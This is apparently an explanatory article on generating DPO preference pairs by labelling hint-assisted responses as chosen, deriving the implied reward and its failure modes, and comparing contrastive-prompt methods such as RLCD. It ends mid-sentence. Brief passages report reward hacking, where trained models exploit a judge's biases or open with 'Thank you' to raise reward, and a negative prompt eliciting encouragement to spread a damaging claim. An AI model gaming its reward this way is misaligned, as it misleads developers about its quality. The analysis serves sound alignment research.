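# Generating preference data from hint-assisted responses

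## Preference pairs, direct preference optimization and hints

A preference pair is language model training data consisting of a question and two responses, one marked as better (the chosen response) and one as worse (the rejected response). After pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to continue text, developers use these pairs to move the model towards the kind of response they want. Judging which response is better tends to be either expensive or unreliable. Hint-based methods avoid this step by having the model answer once with a hint and once without, then treating the response written with the hint as the better one.

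A preference pair might be built from the question of how many positive integers below 1,000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. Of the 999 candidates, 499 are even, 199 are multiples of 5, and 99 are both, so 499 + 199 − 99 = 599 are excluded and 400 remain. Someone who removes only the even numbers gets 500, because they leave in the 100 odd multiples of 5 (5, 15, 25, ..., 995). The chosen response could be one that derives 400, and the rejected response one that answers 500.

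Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this kind of training, points out that the chosen response often isn't correct and only has to be better than the rejected one. Two responses that both end in 500 can still make a useful pair if one of them mentions the multiples of 5.

### Where the labels come from

Labels originally came from human annotators, who read both responses and pick one. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, each comparison costs around a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes building a large preference data set, gives a much lower cost of 10 to 70 cents per pair, with each pair taking between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. But some of its annotators were unpaid authors, and the whole effort took roughly nine months.

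Paying annotators doesn't make their opinions stable either. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two data sets of human feedback and found that annotators' inconsistency leaned in particular directions instead of averaging out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The problem is worst for judgements about values, like these. Whether 400 is the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's values, but a hurried annotator can still approve a tidy argument for 500.

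A judge model is a language model that scores or compares responses in place of a person. Its labels cost less than a cent each, according to Lambert, whose rule of thumb is that AI labels are less noisy than human labels but more biased. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) lists biases documented in earlier studies: judges favour text they wrote themselves, longer responses regardless of quality, and whichever response comes first. A long, confident derivation of 500 would benefit from the bias toward length. Training a model on such labels can compound the damage. In *G-Zero*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that the judge's ability limits how capable the trained model can become, and that the model can learn to exploit the judge's preferences without improving its responses (reward hacking).

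In many pipelines the judge is a reward model, which gives each response a single score. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, which is to sample several responses to a question, commonly five, from the model in training, score them all, and pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest.

The remaining source is a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct. For code, it runs a set of tests. For mathematics, it usually compares the final answer with a known result, so on the counting question it would check whether the answer is 400. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes the common rule-based verifiers for mathematics as large collections of handwritten rules about which expressions count as equal. A verifier takes little compute and is quite hard to influence with flattery, but it needs a known answer or a test,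 and neither exists for a eulogy or career advice.

Verifiers also make mistakes. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), the stored answer was the fraction 448/15625, and a rule-based checker rejected the model's answer of 0.028672, which is the same number. Out of 500 mathematics answers, that checker wrongly rejected 52 and wrongly accepted none. A judge model wrongly rejected 81 of the same answers and wrongly accepted 168, so the rule-based checker was much more accurate for this kind of question. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) find that code tests tend to make the opposite error and pass incorrect programs.

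Annotators, judge models and verifiers all produce some label noise, meaning pairs in which the response marked as chosen is the worse one. How much harm this does depends on how the training method uses the labels.

### From labels to a trained model

A label records which response won but not by how much. To learn from it, one needs an assumption that connects winning with quality, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every response y to a question x a score r(x, y), the reward, and sets the probability that one response beats another to the logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

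$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it.

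Classical reinforcement learning from human feedback fits a reward model to the labelled pairs and then uses reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high-reward responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. Their argument starts from a known result: for any given reward, the best possible model under that penalty takes the starting model's probability for each response, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales so that everything sums to one. The number β is the strength of the penalty. Solving this for the reward gives

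$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\,s(x,y) + \log Z(x)\,\big], \qquad s(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where π is the best model, π_ref the starting one, Z(x) the rescaling factor and s(x, y) the shift, the distance by which the response's log-probability has moved from the starting model. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which makes it very costly even to estimate. But it depends only on the question, so both responses in a pair share it, and it cancels when Bradley-Terry takes the difference. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that a language model can compute. Fitting that expression to the labelled pairs means minimising, on average over all the pairs, the direct preference optimization (DPO) loss:

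$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big)$$

x is the question, y_w the chosen response (w for winner) and y_l the rejected one (l for loser). π_θ is the model in training, with θ for its adjustable weights, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability it gives to the whole response y after the question x. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy, normally made before this training began. s_θ is the shift defined in the previous formula, with π_θ in place of π. It measures how much more or less likely a response has become since the start of training, and is zero if the response's probability has not changed. The loss falls when the chosen response's shift increases relative to the rejected one's.

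β sets how much a given movement counts. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and lowered that of the rejected one by 5, a gap of 10. With β at 0.1 the logistic function receives a 1, the loss has come down from its initial 0.69 to 0.31, and training still has reason to push. With β at 0.5 it receives a 5, the loss is under 0.01, and the push has almost stopped. So a large β keeps the model close to the reference and a small one lets it travel.

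Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues show that the size of the step depends on how badly the model currently orders the pair, judged by how its probabilities have moved from the reference model's. A pair that the model already orders as labelled therefore has little effect, which is sensible when the labels are right. But if a pair is mislabelled and the rest of the data trains the model to order it correctly, the pair keeps a high weight because the model's ordering still contradicts the label. The plain loss treats every label as correct, while conservative DPO, a variant Lambert mentions, assumes that a fixed percentage are wrong.

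The DPO loss rewards only the gap between the two responses, and in practice the probabilities of both often fall, with the rejected one falling faster. Lambert calls this preference displacement and notes that its practical effect is not well understood. On the counting question, training against 500 could also make the chosen derivation of 400 less likely, while a response that appears in no pair becomes more likely. DPO performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning in several comparisons, but it is much simpler to run and is still widely used.

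Even with sound labels, the choice of pairs matters a good deal. Xiao and colleagues drew 200 responses per question and trained models on pairs from different points in the range of reward scores. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, pairing a response two standard deviations above the average with one two below gave a win rate of 48.18% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following. When the rejected response was instead one standard deviation above the average, the win rate was 34.63%. The usual method of pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest gave a win rate about 3 points below that of the best pairing. These results suggest that the responses in a pair can be too close in score for the model to learn much, and that the lowest-scoring response is not the best one to reject. When a pair comes from a hint, there may be no scores to select by, and the difference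 between the two responses depends largely on what the hint contains.

### Hints

A hint is text that helps the model answer a question. It is in the prompt while the model writes a response, but not when the model trains on that response or in later use. Hints are one kind of privileged context, which is information available in training but not in use. Other kinds include worked solutions and system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. *PG-SFT* (2026) traces the idea to work by Vapnik and Izmailov on "learning using privileged information", published in 2015, and cites several later findings that stronger privileged information does not necessarily make the trained model better.

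Hints differ greatly in how much they reveal. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) uses six versions of the help for each of 5,319 mathematics problems. The least detailed gives only the answer. Others give the central method, the key steps in order, a narrative summary, or a polished solution, and the longest gives the complete reasoning from which the shorter texts are derived. Average lengths range from 13 tokens (word fragments) to 4,916. There is no agreed point at which a hint becomes a worked solution. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) uses "hint" to mean the final answer alone.

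The prompt can also tell the model what to do with the hint. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compares a prompt that contains only the problem with one that adds the verified answer and one that adds a full reference solution. Both prompts with hints instruct the model to reason independently, though it may not do so.

An assisted response is one that the model writes when it sees both the question and the hint. An unassisted response is one that it writes when it sees the question alone. Let A(y) be the probability that the model gives to a response y with the hint h in the prompt, and U(y) the probability without it:

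$$A(y) = \pi(y \mid x, h), \qquad U(y) = \pi(y \mid x)$$

The same model gives both probabilities, and only the prompt differs. Any piece of text has both, whichever prompt produced it. A response that removes the even numbers and answers 500 might have a fairly high U but a very low A, if the hint explains the right method. U and A are probabilities of a response's exact text, not of its final answer. Thousands of different responses end in 400, and the probability that the model answers 400 is the sum of their probabilities.

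A does not appear in the DPO loss. The x in the loss is the question without the hint, and if the reference model is the same model that wrote the two responses, as it is in Huang and colleagues' system, then π_ref(y | x) is U(y) for both responses. The hint affects only which texts enter the data set. Training has to make the assisted response more likely given the question alone, where the model might hardly ever have written it.

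Three hints for the counting question cover most of what can happen:

- A method: "Count by inclusion and exclusion. Subtract the multiples of 2 and the multiples of 5, then add back the numbers you subtracted twice."
- The right answer: "The answer is 400."
- A wrong answer: "The answer is 500."

If the hint gives the method, the model still has to do the counting and can make mistakes. If it counts the multiples up to and including 1,000, it gets 500 + 200 − 100 = 600, subtracts that from 999 and answers 399. If the hint gives the right answer, the response will almost certainly end in 400, but the reasoning before it may be a real derivation or a few lines of arithmetic that happen to stop at the required number. If the hint gives the wrong answer, 500, the model may notice the error and write 400 anyway, or it may argue its way to 500 because the prompt included that answer. In the second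 case, if the model would have reached 400 without the hint, preferring the assisted response makes 500 the chosen answer and 400 the rejected one.

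## The labelling rule and what it assumes

The labelling rule takes one assisted and one unassisted response to the same question, and marks the assisted one as chosen (y_w) and the unassisted one as rejected (y_l):

$$y_w \sim A = \pi(\cdot \mid x, h), \qquad y_l \sim U = \pi(\cdot \mid x)$$

The training example contains x, y_w and y_l but not the hint. Huang and colleagues use this rule. Their two prompts are identical except that one adds the hint on an extra line after the question.

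The label is fixed by construction, since it depends only on how each response was generated and not on its content. If the assisted response to the counting question ends in 399 and the unassisted one ends in 400, the assisted response is still labelled as preferred. In their proofs, Huang and colleagues write the label as a variable that could be +1 or −1, then remark that it is always +1 in their system.

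### Four premises

For such a label to be both correct and useful, four things have to be true:

1. The hint improves the model's responses on average.
2. The assisted response is the better one in this particular pair.
3. It is better as a reply to the question alone, for a reader who never saw the hint.
4. The model can learn to write such responses without the hint.

Average improvement is the easiest of these to check, at least where answers are known, because one can count the model's correct answers with and without the help. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) did this in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* with a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, on a test in which it reads a description of some software tools and has to make the right call to one of them. It got 42% of the questions right unaided and 100% when the prompt included a demonstration of a good response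 to the same question. The 100% isn't very informative by itself, because a model should be able to repeat a correct call that is already in its prompt. Shenfeld and colleagues also read 50 of the assisted responses and found the reasoning valid in all of them, which is more convincing.

Anyone who compares the two responses with the hint in view can easily overlook whether the assisted one is better as a reply to the prompt alone. Suppose someone asks for a eulogy for their grandmother, and the hint recommends a story about her sailing trips. The assisted response may be warmer and more specific. But if the person never mentioned sailing, the model has made up a fact about the grandmother, and the labels train it to do so again. The right comparison is between the two texts as replies to the same question, which the labelling rule doesn't make. In their theoretical analysis, Huang and colleagues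 assume that the true preference makes this comparison and that the hint affects only how the model writes the chosen response.

The fourth premise is about training, and even perfect labels don't guarantee it. The closest evidence comes from self-distillation, in which a model without privileged context (the student) learns to imitate the same model with that context (the teacher). *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) judges a context by how well the student performs after training, rather than by any property of the teacher. *DemoPSD* (2026) cites a proof by Yang and colleagues that the student can never reproduce the teacher's probabilities exactly, however large the model, because the teacher's next token depends on text that the student doesn't have. On the counting question, a model could plausibly learn to apply inclusion and exclusion without a reminder, but it is much less clear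 what general skill it could learn from the hint "The answer is 400."

### From the average to the pair

Average improvement doesn't settle which response is better in a given pair. Say that 60% of assisted responses and 40% of unassisted ones are right, and that the two draws are independent. Four combinations are possible:

| | Unassisted right (40%) | Unassisted wrong (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Assisted right (60%)** | 24%, tie | 36%, correct order |
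| **Assisted wrong (40%)** | 16%, reversed order | 24%, tie |

With a hint that raises accuracy by half, the rule orders 36% of the pairs correctly and reverses 16%, and the other 48% tie. The rule therefore mislabels 31% (16/52) of the pairs that differ in correctness.

The correctly ordered pairs exceed the reversed ones by 20 percentage points, which is also the difference in accuracy. That holds whether or not the draws are independent, but the reversed share can be anywhere from 0% to 40%. If the unassisted model always gets the same 40% of questions right, and the hint adds another 20% without making it miss any of those, no pair is reversed. If instead the hint makes the model answer correctly every question it got wrong and incorrectly every question it got right, the averages are still 60% and 40%, but every pair differs in correctness and 40% are reversed. Real hints presumably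 fall somewhere between these extremes. Finding out where requires the accuracy on each question, not just the average over the data set.

For a single question with independent draws, the ratio of reversed pairs to correctly ordered pairs equals the odds without the hint divided by the odds with it, where the odds are the number of right responses for each wrong one. A hint that raises accuracy from 90% to 95% moves the odds from 9 to 19, so the rule mislabels 32% of the pairs that differ in correctness. That is almost the same share as for the hint that raised accuracy from 40% to 60%, but many more of the pairs, 86%, are ties.

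The rule prefers the assisted response even when both responses are right or both are wrong. Such a pair can only train the model on other differences between the responses, such as length, tone or layout. With accuracies of 60% and 40%, nearly half of the pairs are of this kind. That may be desirable for eulogies, which have no correct answer and depend mostly on their wording for quality. For mathematics, much of the training signal then has little to do with the mathematics.

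A verifier could remove the reversed pairs and the ties by checking correctness, but the method is meant largely for questions where no such check is available.

### The reward implied by the labels

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the worse response should win some of the time, and how often it wins indicates how large the difference in reward is. An error rate of 31% therefore doesn't necessarily mean the data is badly damaged. Hint-based labels fit the model exactly for a particular reward.

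Take two different responses, y₁ and y₂, to the same question, and suppose we know that one came from the hinted prompt and one from the plain prompt, but not which is which. If y₁ is the assisted response, the chance of drawing this pair is A(y₁)U(y₂). If y₂ is, the chance is A(y₂)U(y₁). The rule prefers whichever response was assisted, so the probability that it prefers y₁ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{A(y_1)\,U(y_2)}{A(y_1)\,U(y_2) + A(y_2)\,U(y_1)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{A(y_1)}{U(y_1)} - \log\frac{A(y_2)}{U(y_2)}\right)$$

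The second form follows from dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by A(y₁)U(y₂). It is the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{A(y)}{U(y)}$$

A response's reward is high if the hint makes the response much more likely, negative if the hint makes it less likely, and zero if the hint doesn't change its probability.

*Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives this result in a more general setting, where the chosen response comes from one model and the rejected response from another. The paper does not involve hints, but its proof contains the same calculation. That calculation requires only that the two responses come from two distributions and that the label records which came from which, so it applies unchanged when the distributions come from one model with two prompts.

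The rest follows from the result that Rafailov and colleagues start from, that the best model for a given reward is the reference model multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled. Putting in the implied reward gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{A(y)}{U(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

When the reference model is the model that wrote the responses, π_ref is U. At β = 1 the two factors of U cancel and the ideal result of training is A, so the model answers the plain question exactly as it used to answer the question with the hint. At β = 0.5 the ratio is squared, and the trained model exaggerates whatever the hint changed. At β = 2 the trained model moves only part of the way from U to A.

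On the counting question, suppose the unassisted model answers 400 with probability 0.4, and a helpful hint raises this to 0.6. Assume also that a hint doesn't change the mix of wordings among the responses that reach 400, or among those that don't, so we can work with final answers instead of whole texts. At β = 0.5, responses ending in 400 have a total weight of 0.4 × (0.6/0.4)² = 0.9, and the others have 0.6 × (0.4/0.6)² ≈ 0.27. Rescaling gives 400 a probability of 0.77. If a misleading hint instead lowers the model's probability of answering 400 to 0.2, the same arithmetic gives about 0.09.

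| β | Helpful hint, A(400) = 0.6 | Ignored hint, A(400) = 0.4 | Misleading hint, A(400) = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | above 0.99 | 0.40 | below 0.01 |

This calculation already includes the mislabelled pairs. With the helpful hint, the reward of a right response exceeds that of a wrong one by log 2.25, or 0.81. The logistic function converts this to a 69% chance of winning, which matches the 36 out of 52 in the previous table. Fewer reversed pairs would mean a larger difference in reward and a larger movement away from the reference model. So the 31% of wrong labels don't stop the ideal model from improving on a question, as long as the hint makes right responses to it more likely. With the misleading hint, 73% of the pairs that differ in correctness are reversed, so training favours wrong responses.

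The ideal model also depends on the reference model. When the model that wrote the responses is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training a reference model to imitate the chosen responses. With hint-based pairs, this would make π_ref close to A instead of U, and the ideal model at β = 1 would be proportional to A²/U. A U reference gives the same model at β = 0.5, with a probability of 0.77 for 400. Won and colleagues' theorem also assumes a reference model that matches the source of the chosen responses.

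If a question has several hints, the formulas still hold with A replaced by its average over the hints. A bad hint among good ones then weakens the effect on that question.

### A preference for whatever the hint makes more likely

The log-ratio log A(y)/U(y) has no term for quality, so the labels lead to better responses only to the extent that the hint raises the probability of good responses more than that of bad ones. The labels also reward everything else the hint makes more likely.

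Side effects can get a much larger reward than the improvement. Suppose one in ten assisted responses contains the phrase "as the hint suggests", compared with one in ten thousand unassisted responses. The phrase multiplies a response's A/U by 1,000, which gives a reward of about 6.9. The reward for reaching 400 with the helpful hint is only log 1.5, or about 0.4. At β = 1, the ideal model uses the phrase in 10% of its responses, as the hinted model did. At β = 0.5, the share rises to 99%, because squaring the ratio favours whatever is common with the hint and nearly absent without it. The phrase makes no sense to a user who gave no hint. Huang and colleagues say they train the model to favour the structural and stylistic patterns of the assisted responses, which can include this phrase.

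The implied reward can't be used to detect a bad hint either. The average of log A/U over assisted responses is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from U to A, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and is never negative. Its average over unassisted responses is never positive. Assisted responses therefore score at least as high on average as unassisted ones, even if the hint is "The answer is 500." If the implied reward rises during training on such pairs, that shows only that training is working as designed.

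Research on self-distillation has derived the same reward in a different way. Shenfeld and colleagues start from the formula for the best model under a given reward and solve it for the reward, which then depends on an optimal model that nobody has. In place of that optimal model, they use the original model with a demonstration in its prompt. The result is log π(y | x, c) − log π(y | x), where c is the demonstration, which is log A/U in different notation. They call this substitution the In-Context Assumption. It is a strong assumption, because it requires the change that a demonstration causes in the model's behaviour to reflect what the expert was trying to do. They break it into two conditions, that the assisted model scores about as well as the best possible model and that it stays as close to the unassisted model as that score permits. For the second condition, they report that the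 assisted model was 0.68 nats from the original in Kullback-Leibler divergence, against 1.26 for a model trained in the ordinary way to imitate the demonstrations. This is reasonable support for the assumption when the hints are demonstrations of correct tool use, but not when another model has made up the hint with nothing to check it against.

The same ratio also works token by token. In *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (2026), the student writes a response and the teacher, which sees the context, recomputes the probability of each token. Training then reinforces the tokens that the context makes more likely and suppresses those it makes less likely. *Rebellious Student* (2026) interprets the ratio as how much the context revises the model's belief about a token. It also describes a variant in which a verifier checks the final answer and decides the direction of the update, while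 the ratio determines only its size. If the answer is wrong, the tokens that the context favours lose probability. Hint-based labelling lacks this safeguard because its labels are assigned by construction, so the hint determines the direction as well.

*Dr. SoW* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested how well such a ratio judges quality, using two different models in place of two prompts. It scored each response by the log-ratio of its probability under a stronger model to its probability under a weaker one, then checked whether the response people had preferred got the higher score. Across 221 combinations of models, the scores were more accurate when there was a larger gap between the two models on a separate test of how well their responses match human preferences. With almost no gap, accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing. If this carries over to hints, the labels won't be very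 useful unless the assisted model is clearly better than the unassisted one, not just different from it. The analogy is loose, because *Dr. SoW* calculated the ratio to label existing responses, while hint-based labelling never calculates the ratio, which is only implied by how the responses are sampled.

A large difference between A and U is not evidence of quality. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* had the teacher rescore the same student responses with different contexts in its prompt, including a solution to an unrelated problem. It concludes that added context can increase the difference between teacher and student without making the supervision more useful.

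### Where the derivation breaks down

All of this describes the ideal result of training on unlimited data. Won and colleagues confirmed their theory on small artificial models, where they could write down every probability and draw as many pairs as they liked. They assume sufficient coverage, meaning that the data reach the whole space of possible responses, and note that this may not hold elsewhere. A hint-based data set might have one pair per question, which covers only two of an astronomical number of possible responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that the loss provides no signal to raise the probability of good responses that are missing from the pairs, however low the loss gets. If the model rarely derives 400 even with the hint, many questions of this kind will have no correct derivation in the data.

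With so few pairs, the loss also doesn't determine which responses gain probability. The chosen and rejected responses both tend to become less likely. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) attributes part of this to the logarithm in the loss, which is steepest at low probabilities and so gives the rejected response more influence than the chosen one. The numbers for the counting question therefore indicate the direction of the change and its limit, but a real training run may end up somewhere else.

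The ideal solution also treats each question separately. The model could match A on a question in the data by memorising that question's hint, without learning anything that would help with a new question.

Several common choices change the result even with unlimited data. One is temperature, which controls how random sampling is. Huang and colleagues sample both responses at a temperature of 0.7, which concentrates probability on the likelier tokens. A and U in the reward are then sharpened distributions, but the reference model in the loss is normally unsharpened, so U and the reference model no longer cancel exactly at β = 1.

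Length normalization makes a bigger difference. In standard DPO the shift s(x, y) is a sum over all the tokens of a response, so long responses can dominate. Huang and colleagues divide each shift by the number of tokens, |y|. Matching this average to the implied reward gives a different ideal model:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(e^{c}\,\frac{A(y)}{U(y)}\right)^{|y|/\beta}$$

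where c is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The exponent now grows with length, so a response of 400 tokens has twice the exponent of one with 200. If every response had the same length L, this would be standard DPO with β/L in place of β. When lengths vary, in general no value of β gives back the hinted model. Huang and colleagues' own theoretical guarantee is for standard DPO, without the normalization they use in practice.

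Filtering changes the odds that one response is chosen over the other if the filter treats a pair differently depending on which response was assisted. Otherwise, its effect cancels and the implied reward stays log A/U. Huang and colleagues discard a pair when the chosen response is more than 2.5 times as long as the rejected one, but set no limit on how much longer the rejected response can be. A pair with responses of 1,000 and 3,000 characters is therefore kept only when the shorter one is chosen, so the shorter one always wins in the remaining data. A response of 2,000 characters can still win or lose against either of them. No assignment of finite rewards to the three responses fits these results, so the Bradley-Terry model no longer holds exactly.

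Their other filter uses Hint-δ, the average drop per token in the log-probability of the unassisted response when the hint is added to the prompt. This equals the implied reward of the rejected response with its sign reversed, divided by the response's length. Huang and colleagues keep the half of the pairs with the lower values, which removes the pairs whose rejected responses have the lowest implied reward per token. Unfiltered training would push those responses down hardest. A response of this kind can still enter the data as a chosen one if the model writes it despite the hint, because the filter scores only the rejected responses. Their guarantee allows some wrong labels after filtering, but it assumes that they aren't concentrated in a direction that the rest of the data hardly covers, and it doesn't show that the filter achieves this.

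## Labels fixed by the prompt: contrasting instructions

Hint-based labelling is a variation on an earlier method, reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation (*RLCD*; Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023). In RLCD, a model answers each question twice, once with a positive prompt that asks for a wanted attribute, such as harmlessness, and once with a negative prompt that asks for its opposite. The response to the positive prompt is always labelled as chosen.

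Yang and colleagues formatted each conversation as a script, with "Assistant" and a colon before each reply, and inserted a short description of the next reply in parentheses before its colon. For harmlessness, they wrote 16 pairs of positive and negative descriptions, such as "ethical and moral response" and "unethical and immoral response", and picked one pair at random each time. To widen the difference, they also attached the opposite description to the assistant's earlier replies. In one conversation, the user wants to spread a damaging claim about someone. The model replied under the positive prompt that this was a bad idea because the claim was probably false, but encouraged the user to go ahead under the negative prompt.

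The instructions are used only to generate the pairs, and the remaining steps are those of classical reinforcement learning from human feedback. Training a copy of the original language model on the pairs produces a reward model, here called the preference model, which the PPO algorithm then uses for reinforcement learning.

Yang and colleagues give two rules for writing the prompts. The positive prompt should be more likely than the negative one to produce the wanted attribute, and the two should otherwise be worded as similarly as possible, to keep out differences unrelated to the attribute. They found that similar wording often deserves more attention than the strength of the contrast, because training amplifies even a slight contrast.

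### Comparison with judge labels

Every experiment trained LLaMA-7B, a small open model with no previous preference training. Either LLaMA-7B itself or the larger LLaMA-30B generated the pairs. One alternative method sampled two responses to the same prompt and had the model that wrote them judge which was better. Another, context distillation, trained the model to imitate its responses to the positive prompt and used no rejected responses. Annotators compared 200 pairs of outputs for each test. Each cell below gives two scores that add up to 9, with the score for contrasting instructions first, so 4.5 each is a tie.

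| | Judge labels, 7B data | Judge labels, 30B data | Context distillation, 7B data | Context distillation, 30B data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmlessness** | 5.62 / 3.38 | 4.71 / 4.29 | 4.51 / 4.49 | 4.80 / 4.20 |
| **Helpfulness** | 5.88 / 3.12 | 4.51 / 4.49 | 5.73 / 3.27 | 5.72 / 3.28 |
| **Story outlines** | 5.97 / 3.03 | 4.76 / 4.24 | 5.67 / 3.33 | 5.78 / 3.22 |

The lead over judge labels was large with the 7B generator but almost disappeared with the 30B one. In GPT-4's evaluation of a larger sample, the judge-labelled method won on story outlines at 30B, by 64.1% to 35.9%.

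This is probably because the larger model was a better judge. Yang and colleagues tested this by keeping the pairs from the contrasting prompts and having the model relabel them. GPT-4 preferred the helpfulness results from the original labels 86.3% of the time at 7B, but only 47.3% at 30B. LLaMA-30B is a very weak judge by current standards, so the large lead at 7B is little evidence of how the method would compare with a good judge today.

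The contrast seems to matter, since a better prompt alone doesn't explain the lead. When both responses in the judge-labelled pairs came from the positive prompt, GPT-4 still preferred the contrasting method for helpfulness 89.9% of the time at 7B.

Length might explain some of the lead in helpfulness. On the helpfulness questions, the model trained on contrasting 7B pairs wrote 118 tokens on average, compared with 35 for the model trained on judge-labelled pairs. At 30B the averages were 108 and 85, and the lead in helpfulness had nearly vanished. Context distillation at 30B averaged only 38 tokens and still lost clearly. Yang and colleagues suggest that longer responses may really be more helpful, which is plausible when the alternative is a sentence or two, but the annotators' scores can't separate the effect of better content from that of greater length.

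### How often the labels were right

To check the labels, Yang and colleagues trained a separate reward model on human preferences and counted how often it agreed with them. These figures measure agreement with an imperfect model, not true accuracy:

| | Contrasting instructions | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmlessness, 7B** | 54% | 44% |
| **Helpfulness, 7B** | 68% | 56% |
| **Harmlessness, 30B** | 60% | 46% |
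| **Helpfulness, 30B** | 74% | 66% |

The labels were only 54% accurate, barely better than chance, yet the model trained on them became noticeably less harmful. Doubtful labels are easy to find among the published examples. In one, a user insists that fat people smell. Given the negative prompt, the 30B model responded with a sympathetic message about the stigma fat people face. Given the positive prompt, it mostly questioned whether the user had ever met a fat person. The rule labeled the second response as the better one because it came from the positive prompt.

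They analyze theoretically when the instruction is a better guide than a judge. They assume that response quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean set by the prompt. The judge observes each response's quality with a random error, also with a standard deviation of 1, and picks the response that looks better. If both responses come from the same prompt, the judge is right 75% of the time. On close pairs, whose qualities differ by at most 0.2, it is right only 52.8% of the time.

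The accuracy of the contrasting labels depends on the gap between the two means. With a gap of 3, the labels are right for 57.4% of close pairs and about 98% of all pairs. They do better than chance on close pairs because the positive response is more likely to be slightly above the negative one than slightly below it. But a very large gap makes nearly all pairs easy, which leaves few hard ones for training the preference model.

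In this model, the measured label accuracy of 74% corresponds to a gap of about 0.9, much smaller than the assumed gap of 3. At a gap of 0.9, the labels are right for only 52% of close pairs, roughly the same as the assumed judge. The real judges were also less accurate than the assumed one, so the instruction may still have had an advantage on close helpfulness pairs, but only of about one percentage point.

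### Why a hint breaks the matched-wording rule

When two prompts have nearly the same wording, most of their side effects cancel. The reward implied by the labels is the log-ratio of a response's probabilities under the two prompts, so a habit that both prompts encourage equally doesn't affect the reward. For example, if putting a description in parentheses makes the model write more formally, it does so for both responses.

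Hint-based labelling compares a prompt that contains a hint with one that doesn't, so nothing offsets the effects of the extra text. A hint that explains inclusion and exclusion may lead the model to name the method, number its steps and write a longer derivation. A hint written as a list may lead it to write more lists.

Small differences in style can have very large effects if they are consistent. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train a small Llama model on pairs in which the chosen response had three sections with bold headings and the rejected one had two. The model's average rose from 5.9 such sections per response to 81.1, and almost every word became a heading. When both responses had three sections, the average hardly changed. Real pairs differ in many ways, so an effect this extreme is unlikely, but a hint that regularly adds a heading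 or two would push training in the same direction.

Matched wording can't remove biases that come with the attribute itself. Yang and colleagues deleted many mentions of politeness from their prompts after the model quickly learned to raise its reward by starting most responses with "Thank you" or "Sorry". When the descriptions mentioned only harmlessness, the trained model often avoided harm by writing something irrelevant.

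A hint-based method could follow the rule by generating the rejected response with a worse hint of the same form instead of no hint. For the counting question, the good hint might be "Subtract the multiples of 2 and the multiples of 5, then add back the numbers you subtracted twice", and the bad one "Subtract the multiples of 2 and the multiples of 5, and add nothing back", which gives 301. The two responses would probably have similar wording and layout. However, someone has to write the bad hint, and the rejected response may contain a mistake the model would never make by itself.

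This would also change what the model ideally learns. With a hint on one side only, the ideal result of DPO at β = 1 is the assisted model. With two hints, the ideal model gives each response a probability proportional to its unassisted probability times the ratio of its probabilities under the good and bad hints. Suppose the model answers 400 with probability 0.4 unassisted, 0.6 with the good hint and 0.2 with the bad hint. Responses ending in 400 then have a total weight of 0.4 × 0.6/0.2 = 1.2, and the others have 0.6 × 0.4/0.8 = 0.3. The trained model would answer 400 with probability 1.2/(1.2 + 0.3) = 0.8, which is better than the 0.6 it reached with the good hint.

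### Scoring the pairs with the model's own probabilities

An obvious objection to the method is that the positive prompt doesn't guarantee the better response. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, point out that sampling is random and that a model can misunderstand its instructions. Their method, DLMA, keeps the contrasting prompts but gives each pair a score, computed from the model's own probabilities:

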